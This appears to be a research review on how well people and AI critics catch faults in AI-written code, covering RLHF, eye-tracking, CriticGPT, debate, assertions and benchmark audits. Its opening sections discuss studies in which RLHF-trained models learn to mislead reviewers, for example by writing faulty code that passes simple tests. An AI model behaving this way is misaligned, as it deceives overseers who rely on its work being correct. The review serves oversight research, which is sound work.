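Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the training code from this work for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that in the story task, the code cut off each story after a few hundred words, although the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They estimate that the remaining text was too short to settle the answer for 86–88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the story at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing but has no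 way to learn which answers are correct.

They then gave both models the full story, made some smaller corrections and used a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy was barely above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore also depend on the choice of model.

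Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information by design, since real raters don't have time to check long documents either. That is true of many raters, but Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these limits and presents its setup as standard practice. Their objection seems right, because readers of the original would have assumed that both models had access to the story. The story results are therefore weak evidence about how developers normally train models.

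The programming results are more reliable because the reward came from running the program, so it did depend on whether the code worked. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The programs may have been hard to read partly because this limit pushed the model towards dense code. But the version trained on true correctness presumably had the same limits, and it misled people much less.

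Chandna and colleagues retrained only the story model and did not repeat either human study. They accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice. The evidence for code is one experiment with ten reviewers, in which the model was trained on a reward that imitated human checking but did not use human verdicts. The direction of the effect is plausible, but this evidence does not justify expecting the same 18-point increase in another model.

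### Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code

Reviewers might read code more carefully if they know that a model wrote it. Khojah and colleagues tested this with an eye tracker on 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with seven years of experience on average. Each had up to ten minutes to review each of four Python files of about 77 lines. In two of the files, a comment marked one or two passages as the work of "CodeForgeAI", a tool the researchers had invented, and gave the date and the prompt. In fact, people had written all of the code before October 2021, and the researchers had planted faults in it. Every passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

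The eye tracker recorded how long the reviewers' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between resting points. Short jumps usually mean line-by-line reading, and long ones mean scanning.

Participants looked longer at code with the label. They spent about 5 seconds more than the usual 15 on a six-line passage, and an extra 15 seconds, an increase of 60%, on a 25-line passage. The label made little difference to very short passages, and it didn't change the length of the jumps. Many participants said they had read the AI code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they had only read it for longer.

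That conclusion depends on jump length being a good measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a function twice in the same way spends more time on it without changing the length of their jumps, and may find the fault only on the second reading. Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, though finding a bug is also a reason to keep looking at it. Khojah and colleagues didn't score whether their own participants found the planted faults, so their experiment can't show whether the extra time helped.

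The label also contained the prompt, and 14 participants said they had used it. Some treated it as a requirement and went back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. Part of the extra time may therefore have come from comparing the code with the prompt rather than from suspicion of AI. The comparison could be worth that time, because a reviewer of the shop's delivery change who sees "£50 or more" in the prompt has a good chance of noticing that the code requires more than £50. The prompt wouldn't help with the vouchers unless it mentioned them.

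Twenty of the 32 reviewers said the label made no difference to how they reviewed. The other twelve looked for different things depending on what they already believed about AI, which they couldn't check from the label. A test manager who expected AI to get the logic right concentrated on code quality. A developer with two years' experience expected logical errors that tests would miss, and looked for those.

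According to Khojah and colleagues, a 2020 eye-tracking study by Bertram and others found that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. This would be a poor strategy for reviewing code from a model like the one Wen and colleagues trained, because its faulty programs pass simple tests.

### Fixing code that is known to be wrong

Students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland had an easier task, because they knew that their code was faulty. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 917 of these students on five small problems in C. The students described what they wanted, and a model (GPT-4o-mini) wrote the program. If the program failed a set of hidden tests, the students received it unchanged, with the failures shown. If it passed, the system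 prompted the model to insert a realistic bug, checked that the new version ran but failed the tests, and gave the students that version instead. An inserted bug might make a loop run one step too far or count each item twice.

The instructors had warned the class that the model was likely to make mistakes, but students couldn't see which kind they were dealing with. The table gives their first response to each.

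| | Model's own failure | Inserted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code directly | 45% | 68% |
| First response solved the problem | 51% | 90% |
| Characters changed when editing (median) | 24 | 4 |

Inserted bugs aren't necessarily easier in themselves. The system inserted a bug only after the student had described the task properly and the model had produced a correct program. The model's own failures often came from students asking for the wrong thing, and they more often dealt with those failures by rewriting the prompt.

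Even beginners can usually repair a small slip in an otherwise correct program once a failing test has revealed it, but someone approving code often has no failing test. The typical repair in this study changed four characters. The £50 mistake in the delivery code can be fixed by adding one character, yet both of the shop's tests pass. Pădurean and colleagues' figure of 90% therefore shows how well people fix such faults, not what share they would notice.

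### Learning with an assistant that writes the code

Wen and colleagues' reviewers relied on tests when they couldn't follow a program. How often reviewers get stuck like this depends on how well they read code, a skill programmers have mostly learned by writing and debugging code themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether working with AI interferes with that learning.

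The participants in one experiment were 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that saw their code and would write the solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

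The group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%. The AI group's score was therefore 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter, although Anthropic's account of the study gives the gap as 17%. The AI group finished around two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors. One likely reason is that the group without AI got more practice, since it had to deal with errors three times as often, according to The Decoder.

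Scores seemed to depend on how participants used the assistant. Twelve who relied on it to write or debug their code averaged below 40%. Another twelve, who asked it for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, averaged 65% or more. Two of these had it write the code and then asked it about the result, and they scored 86%. But participants chose their own approach, and the curious ones might have learned more under any conditions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds that these groups are small and that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of the difference.

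The average effect differs across other trials of learning with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, it lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin's gap was larger, at 0.74. The trials were more consistent in finding that people who asked for explanations or hints tended to do well and people who asked for finished answers did badly, although these comparisons also depend on how participants chose to use the assistant.

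Shen and Tamkin's experiment is only indirectly linked to code review, because nobody in it reviewed a change and the quiz came minutes after the task. The participants were also learning something new, so the results give no reason to think that an engineer with twenty years of experience will forget how to read code. They are more relevant to the supply of future reviewers, and to engineers who submit agent-written code that uses a library they don't know.

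### Short puzzles and real codebases

The puzzles in Wen and colleagues' experiment came with complete descriptions, and each program was self-contained. Khojah and colleagues removed code that depended on other files. These choices make sense in a controlled experiment, but they exclude faults like the voucher problem. Reviewers would probably catch fewer faults in a real codebase they didn't know, though maintainers who know theirs well might catch more.

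Wen and colleagues' reviewers used more than nine of their ten minutes on average, so many would probably have continued if they could. An engineer deciding whether to merge a payment system can spend a whole afternoon on the review. When human approval is used for training, however, ten minutes is a long time, since Wen and colleagues note that people who rate chatbot answers often spend about one minute.

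Reviewers in these experiments also had good reason to expect faults. About half of the programs that Wen and colleagues showed them were wrong, and the Auckland students had been warned. At work, a reviewer may approve dozens of sound changes before seeing a faulty one, and their attention may slip. If so, the experiments overstate how vigilant reviewers are at work.

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) studied conditions closer to ordinary work. They watched seven students and seven professionals program for an hour each with AI tools, on their own or open-source projects. Of the 2,013 actions they recorded, 808 involved AI. The researchers judged that 48.8% of all actions showed some cognitive bias, and that actions involving AI were more likely to show one. The bias they most often identified in actions involving AI was "instant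 gratification". These labels depend on judgement, and if a definition of bias covers about half of what programmers do, few of the actions it covers may be harmful.

A firmer measure is the share of actions involving AI that participants had to undo, redo or discard, which was 29.4%. Knowing the project evidently didn't stop them from accepting or trying things that they later regretted. But this figure covers only the problems that the developers noticed within the hour, and the sessions had no list of known faults from which to count the ones they missed.

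## Experiments on people helped by AI critics and debates

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, unaided reviewers approved nearly half of the faulty programs they saw. One possible remedy is to give reviewers a critic, a model that describes the faults it finds in another model's work, so that they only have to check each reported fault.

An early test at OpenAI used summaries rather than code. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to imitate human-written critiques. They then gave people a text, a question about it and a short summary answering the question, and asked them to list every flaw they could find in the summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight flaws suggested by the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

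People given suggestions listed about 50% more flaws than people working alone. In summaries the model had written, they found at least one flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% for people working alone. Most of the extra flaws were minor, often something the summary had left out, but people with suggestions also found a larger number of serious ones.

Readers might have listed more complaints only because they accepted bad suggestions. To test this, the researchers had some people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with suggestions and 27% of the time without them. The writers also judged whether each complaint was valid, and the share of valid complaints was almost the same with suggestions (71%) as without them (73%).

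The critic did this even though raters found its critiques less helpful than those written by people. A critic that is worse than a person can therefore still help that person if it points out some flaws they would have missed.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. Its critic, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long since surpassed. Maja Trębacz, one of the researchers, later worked on the AI reviewer that OpenAI deployed.

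Training a critic on human ratings runs into the problem that the critic is supposed to solve. A rater who can't find the bug in a program can't tell that a critique has missed it. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by planting bugs:

1. Contractors took Python code that ChatGPT had written and edited it to contain a subtle bug. They described the bug as if they had caught it in review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts.
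2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each one mentioned the planted bug, missed other serious problems, invented a problem or complained about trivia, and gave it an overall score.
3. The researchers trained the critic by RLHF, with a reward model that predicted the overall scores.

In one example, the original function made several separate empty lists. The altered version put the same list in every position, so adding an item to one would add it to all of them. A rater who knows this can easily see whether a critique has caught the bug. Contractors agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of the bug.

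The remaining difficulty was how much the critic should report, since recall and precision pulled against each other here too. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure that runs after training. It forces the critic to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, generates four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and extends each with a further quotation. After four rounds there are 28 critiques to choose from, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

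reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and has two comments, while another scores 1.7 and has four. The first ranks higher with no length bonus, but a bonus of 0.2 per comment puts the second ahead, 2.5 to 2.4. By changing the bonus, a user can get more complete or more cautious critiques without retraining the critic. The researchers don't know which setting would be best for training other models, because finding out would require a separate round of data collection for each setting.

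### What the 63% figure measures

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by other contractors in 63% of comparisons on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, and in more than 80% on planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did.

The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about fifty minutes on a critique, and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews. Gaps in the contractors' knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs also contributed. The researchers accept that some people could have beaten the critic.

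The 63% figure measures which critique contractors preferred, and a contractor had already noticed every natural error in that comparison, so it provides little evidence about natural errors that people miss. Another test examined such errors more directly. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless, and whenever it reported a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to another contractor. In 24% of these cases, the critique led to a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time. Most of these answers weren't code, and the critic had selected the answers in the first group, so some of the difference may come from which answers it picked. Even then, the critic would be useful for choosing which answers to recheck.

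McAleese and colleagues also tested contractors working with the critic. Each contractor received a review form prefilled with the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. These teams wrote more complete critiques than contractors alone, and caught about as many bugs as the critic alone while inventing fewer. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them, so they mainly improved precision, while most of the recall came from the critic.

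These results come from short pieces of code; the altered programs averaged about 400 tokens. The critic saw one block of code and couldn't open other files, so it couldn't have found the voucher problem in the invented shop. The researchers didn't investigate bugs spread over many lines, and they acknowledge that the rate of false alarms remained high. They also didn't train a model on ratings that contractors made with a critic's help, which would have directly tested whether critics improve RLHF.

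### Starting from an AI-written review

In ordinary code review, an AI reviewer often comments before a person has read the change. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects experienced developers. The 29 participants had programmed for 11 years on average, and all but one were working as professional developers. They reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines in which the researchers had planted issues.

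Developers reviewed the program under three conditions: unaided, starting from a review by GPT-4, and starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote the last review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was generated automatically.

| | Unaided | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
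| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |
| Confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The GPT-4 review made the final reviews longer, but the developers found no more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3, and the planted ones averaged 2.2, while GPT-4's additional suggestions averaged 1.6. So with GPT-4's help, the developers reported more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones. They were no faster, and the differences in time and the small rise in confidence could be due to chance.

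GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers given these reviews had kept all of those issues and found the rest at the same rate as developers working alone, they would have found half of the remaining 58%, for a total of 71%, but they found 50%. The issues GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find, which would explain part of the shortfall. But the developers' comments also clustered around the places GPT-4 had flagged. They commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for developers working alone.

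Each condition contained only 24 reviews, and Tufano and colleagues warn that the study may have been too small to detect some effects. Most of the planted issues affected maintainability, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, so the result is weaker evidence about bugs than about review in general. GPT-4 did miss some serious bugs, however. In a number-conversion program, for example, it didn't mention that the code used base 8 for hexadecimal, which is base 16.

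### Errors of commission and omission

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's verdict instead of checking the code oneself. It can cause errors of commission, where the reviewer acts on something wrong that the tool reported, and errors of omission, where the reviewer misses something because the tool didn't report it.

Suppose a critic examines the shop's delivery change. If the critic wrongly states that the code gives free delivery on an order of exactly £50, and the reviewer approves the change because of that, the reviewer has made an error of commission. If the critic comments only on a variable name, and the reviewer fixes the name and never thinks about vouchers, the reviewer has made an error of omission. In both cases, the reviewer approves a faulty change. A reviewer can also make an error of commission by accepting a false alarm and having sound code rewritten.

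Contractors who worked with CriticGPT made some errors of commission, since their critiques contained more invented problems than those of contractors working alone. The shortfall in Tufano and colleagues' experiment looks more like omission. Omissions are harder to notice outside an experiment because, unlike false comments, they leave no record that someone can check later.

Advice to check every comment carefully reduces only errors of commission, in which reviewers accept a wrong comment. It may increase omissions, in which they miss problems the tool didn't flag, because checking comments leaves less time for reading the rest of the code. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, the complete review was correct about all the planted issues, but developers still had to read, understand and confirm each comment, and they saved no time.

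Much smaller things than an AI-written review can shift a reviewer's attention. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and others with 106 participants, in which people were more likely to find a bug in the files they inspected first. In an experiment by Spadini and others with 85 participants, existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have missed. For example, a comment about a missing check in one function may prompt a reviewer to look for missing checks elsewhere.

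Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers write their own review before seeing the automatic one. Developers would then still search the code independently, and the AI's comments could add to what they find. But they couldn't expect to save time this way, and the experiment didn't test this approach.

### Checking an answer that is usually right

People learn to be careful with an AI system that is often wrong, but staying careful is harder when the system is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report two studies of this problem. They discuss both automation bias and confirmation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

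The questions came from law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), so most participants knew little about the subjects. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI's answer was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers.

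Participants had some ability to tell when the model was wrong. After the conversation, the odds they gave to its original answer rose about 4.5-fold when that answer was right and about 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Ideally, the odds would have fallen when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant had reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

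The second study gave people much more time. Its 106 participants, all freelancers, each spent about 16 hours on 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had generated to help them check its answer.

People with the list averaged 73% correct and people without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the AI's 75%. In both groups, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Looking things up can therefore feel like checking an answer without working as a check, because people may search for support for the answer they have already read.

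The protocols in these studies gave no overall advantage over consulting the model, and people could have done at least as well by accepting its answers unread. To do better, a reviewer has to reject the model's wrong answers at a higher rate than its right ones, and by enough to make up for the right answers they reject.

### Hearing both sides

Considering the opposite view can reduce confirmation bias, so half of the participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong. Across all the questions, they scored 73% and the others 69%, but the analysis found no reliable overall benefit.

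Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate between two AI models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 human participants across five experiments. The debates concerned little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. A judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each spoke three times, and chose again. The researchers grouped the judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

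The debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison setup called consultancy, other judges questioned a single model that argued for one of the two statements. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The rise of 16 points makes debate look better than the final scores do, because the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and ended nine points above it. The experiments averaged about a hundred participants each, and a nine-point gap between groups of that size could easily arise by chance. The debate group's final score of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted combination of several judges' votes gave a better result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

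Carro and colleagues also used weaker AI models as judges, with mixed results. When the researchers did not assign the models a starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. In these settings, the contrast in the paper's title is less clear than it sounds, because the models started at about 85% and had much less room to improve than the people did. The results still count against assuming that a cheaper model can replace a human judge without loss.

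In earlier experiments summarised by Carro and colleagues, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. A code reviewer falls somewhere between these cases, because they can open every file but won't have time to in a large codebase. A debater who quotes the right three lines from the voucher file may therefore help as much as one with information the reviewer can't see, but this is a guess, since none of these debates was about code.

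### Finding faults and reaching a verdict

AI critics helped people most clearly when the task was to list faults. In the same two OpenAI projects, they helped much less when people had to say which of two pieces of work was better. Saunders and colleagues first tried their critic on a task where people compared two answers. Human-written critiques made the comparisons more accurate, but model-written critiques produced only a small gain that could have been due to chance.

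McAleese and colleagues had a similar result when they showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, only one of which passed the tests, and gave them 20 minutes to pick it without running the code. Providing one critique of each solution made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had generated many solutions to find a suitable pair but gave the critic only one attempt at each. A developer who can make thousands of attempts at writing code, but only one at checking it, would face the same imbalance.

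Code review ends in a decision about whether to approve a change, so these two negative results matter more for it than their place in the appendices suggests. A longer list of faults improves that decision only if the list includes a fault that should block the change and the reviewer recognises that it should.

The length of the work also seems to matter, though no experiment has isolated its effect. Saunders and colleagues chose long passages because they expected help to have a larger effect there. That makes sense if people skip parts of a long text and the model does not. But longer code changes often depend on other files, and a critic that sees only the change may miss the same things as a hurried reviewer.

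A more accurate critic should help more, and accuracy has changed a great deal since these experiments. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 pull requests. The model recommended about 2.4 times as many changes but found only 10% of the issues the humans had raised. By contrast, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AI reviewer tested in July 2026 found 71.9% of a set of known bugs in open-source projects, up from 47.7% for the best in February. Unlike CriticGPT, the July reviewer could also search the whole repository.

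If a critic finds 72% of the bugs, a reviewer who only confirms its comments can also find up to 72%. That would be more than the 50% of planted issues that Tufano and colleagues' developers found alone, though the tasks were different. A better critic can therefore improve the result even if people rely on it just as heavily. But the remaining bugs would be the ones it didn't mention, and Tufano and colleagues' results suggest that people look less hard for those. None of these experiments paired human reviewers with a critic as strong as the best ones of 2026, so it is unknown how much people would add to such a critic.

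### Better than the person or better than the AI

Many of the apparent disagreements between these studies come from differences in what they compare. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study did much better after talking to the model than before, but worse than the model alone, so the same data could count as a success or a failure. Contractors working with CriticGPT likewise did better than contractors working alone, but their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own.

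Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and others that found this pattern more widely. Across 106 experiments, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. If that holds for code review, adding a person will help less as AI reviewers improve, unless the person knows something the AI does not.

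Such knowledge may explain a more hopeful result from 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who questioned a chatbot gave more accurate answers than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suggest that some of the gain came from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the chatbot's. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

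People may keep that advantage for longer in code review than in a quiz about law or medicine. For example, a maintainer may know how the shop's owners want to treat vouchers from a conversation that no model has had access to. But the maintainer has no such private knowledge about whether the program could corrupt data when two processes run at once, and a strong AI critic may already be more accurate on that question.

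The right baseline depends on the purpose of the review. A company that wants fewer bugs benefits if reviewers catch more with a critic than without one. An AI laboratory that uses human ratings to correct a model also needs reviewers to do better than they would by accepting the model's answers, because otherwise their ratings can't reliably correct it.

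## Checking tests, specifications and proofs instead of code

Even with a critic or a debate, the reviewer still has to judge the code. Some researchers would instead have a person approve a short statement of what the code must do, and have a machine check that the code does it. In 2024, Madeline Endres and others proposed that models write small checks alongside their code, so that developers could review the checks instead of the whole implementation. Endres later helped test whether developers can do this, in an experiment that Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) report in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*.

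### What the machine guarantees

A test guarantees the least. If the online shop's program passes a test for an order of exactly £50, it handles that order correctly but could still get an order of £51 wrong. The reviewer must judge whether the expected results are right and whether the chosen inputs would expose the likely mistakes. The inputs are harder to judge because a list of tests doesn't show which ones are missing. A model can also learn to pass simple tests with faulty code, as Wen and colleagues' model did.

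An assertion is a condition that a program checks while it runs, stopping with an error if the condition is false. It can be used to check a postcondition, which is a condition that must hold when a function returns. For the shop, the postcondition might be that delivery is free if the goods come to £50 or more, and costs £4.99 otherwise. The assertion checks every order, including those nobody thought to test, but it catches a fault only when an order triggers that fault, which may be after release. The reviewer has to judge whether the condition is right and covers everything that matters.

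A proof covers every permitted input before the program runs. The developer writes a formal specification containing the postconditions and any preconditions (limits on the inputs). A verifier accepts the program only if a proof shows that its results always satisfy the specification. Most of the research uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; Verus, which checks Rust programs; or Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof.

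Someone still has to read the specification, even though nobody has to read the proof. If the specification repeats the mistake in the shop's code and gives free delivery only above £50, the verifier will accept the code as correct. If it leaves out vouchers, the proof will succeed even if the code doesn't handle them as the owners want.

### Judging one-line assertions

Kaufman and colleagues asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge AI-written postconditions. The researchers took 26 short functions from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, and for each chose one correct and one incorrect postcondition written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each participant saw ten items, each with a function, its written description and one postcondition. Participants had to assume the code was right and say whether the postcondition described it correctly.

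Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right, so a team couldn't find the wrongly approved postconditions by asking reviewers how sure they were. The researchers found no evidence that experienced programmers did better.

One of the functions, `has_close_elements`, should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model wrote an assertion for it that begins with `not ret or`, where `ret` is the function's result. If `ret` is true, the rest of the assertion requires the list to contain two unequal numbers, `i` and `j` (`i != j`), that differ by less than the threshold.

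The assertion has two errors. Its opening makes it pass whenever the function returns false, so it checks only half of the required behaviour. For example, for the list [1.0, 1.1] and a threshold of 0.5, the right answer is true, but a faulty function that returned false would pass.

The second error makes the assertion fail on correct code. The condition `i != j` is meant to prevent the assertion from comparing a list entry with itself, but `i` and `j` are the numbers themselves, not their positions in the list. In the list [2.0, 2.0], the two numbers are zero apart, so a correct function returns true. The assertion skips this pair because the values are equal, finds no other pair, and stops the program. A coding agent told to satisfy the assertion might then break the function by making it ignore duplicates. Programmers usually use `i` and `j` for positions, which probably makes the mistake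 harder to see.

For this function, 77% of participants recognised the correct postcondition, but only 18% identified the incorrect one. For a function that finds the elements two lists have in common, the figures were 92% and 10%. The pattern reversed for the function `match_parens`, where 82% identified the incorrect postcondition and 18% recognised the correct one, so participants weren't simply approving everything.

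Most items came with a comment that explained the postcondition in English. Some comments matched the postcondition exactly, while others were too strict, too loose or both. Kaufman and colleagues found that comments didn't improve accuracy overall, and even exact ones had no significant benefit over no comment. Participants were significantly less accurate with comments that left out part of the postcondition than with exact ones. These incomplete comments also raised confidence to 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 without a comment, a statistically significant increase. Accuracy was 54% with incomplete comments and 63% without a comment, a difference the researchers call anecdotal.

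Ten more programmers thought aloud while they judged five of the functions. They tended to do well where they could match each part of the assertion to a phrase in the description. Matching reveals a missing requirement but is less useful for a slip such as `i != j`, where the right part is present but does the wrong thing. When participants decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through an input that would break it, mostly to confirm a suspicion. In the main experiment, participants took 123 seconds on average to identify an incorrect postcondition and 97 seconds to accept one. Requiring reviewers to try an input before they approve might help, though the study didn't test this.

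The effect on a team depends on how often the AI's assertions are right. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 assertions if 90% were correct and reviewers judged them as accurately as these participants did.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct assertions | 666 | 234 | 900 |
| Incorrect assertions | 51 | 49 | 100 |
| Total | 717 | 283 | 1,000 |

About 7% of the accepted assertions are wrong, compared with 10% before review, but the reviewers also reject 26% of the good assertions, nearly five for every bad one they catch. If a second reviewer also had to approve each assertion and made independent mistakes, the share of wrong ones would fall to 5%, but the team would lose 45% of the good ones. A second reviewer would help less in practice, because some errors get past almost everyone.

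The functions in this experiment were short and self-contained, and Kaufman and colleagues expect people to do worse on more complex code. Newer models presumably write fewer wrong assertions than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, which would lower the starting figure of 10%. Reviewers with the same accuracy would still reduce it by only about 30%.

### Auditing the tests

The tests in well-known AI benchmarks have had more scrutiny than most companies' own tests, and many are still faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model is given a description of each problem and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Before OpenAI released the set in 2024, three experts independently reviewed every candidate problem.

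The company audited the benchmark again for *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation. The tests for one pylint problem, for example, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. One such problem came from a change that fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

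Flaws like these make tests reject good code. Tests can also be too weak to reject bad code, and weak tests are more likely to lead reviewers to approve code wrongly. An audit of problems that a model often failed is unlikely to find many weak tests, because models tend to pass weak tests.

OpenAI found more broken tasks when it audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of 731 public tasks that it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%).

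The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-led review chose it in 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the agents missed more than half of the weak tests. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Another audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That figure doesn't include weak tests.

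A model can also pass a flawed test because its training data included the answer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that the leading system scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. That system failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI had classed as extremely difficult or impossible to solve because of their flaws. A likely explanation is that the solutions were in its training data. In one problem, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled it from a project's release notes.

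### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

A change that passes sound tests may still not be good enough to merge. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told which were which.

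The maintainers approved 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. On this scale, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the original problem or broke other code.

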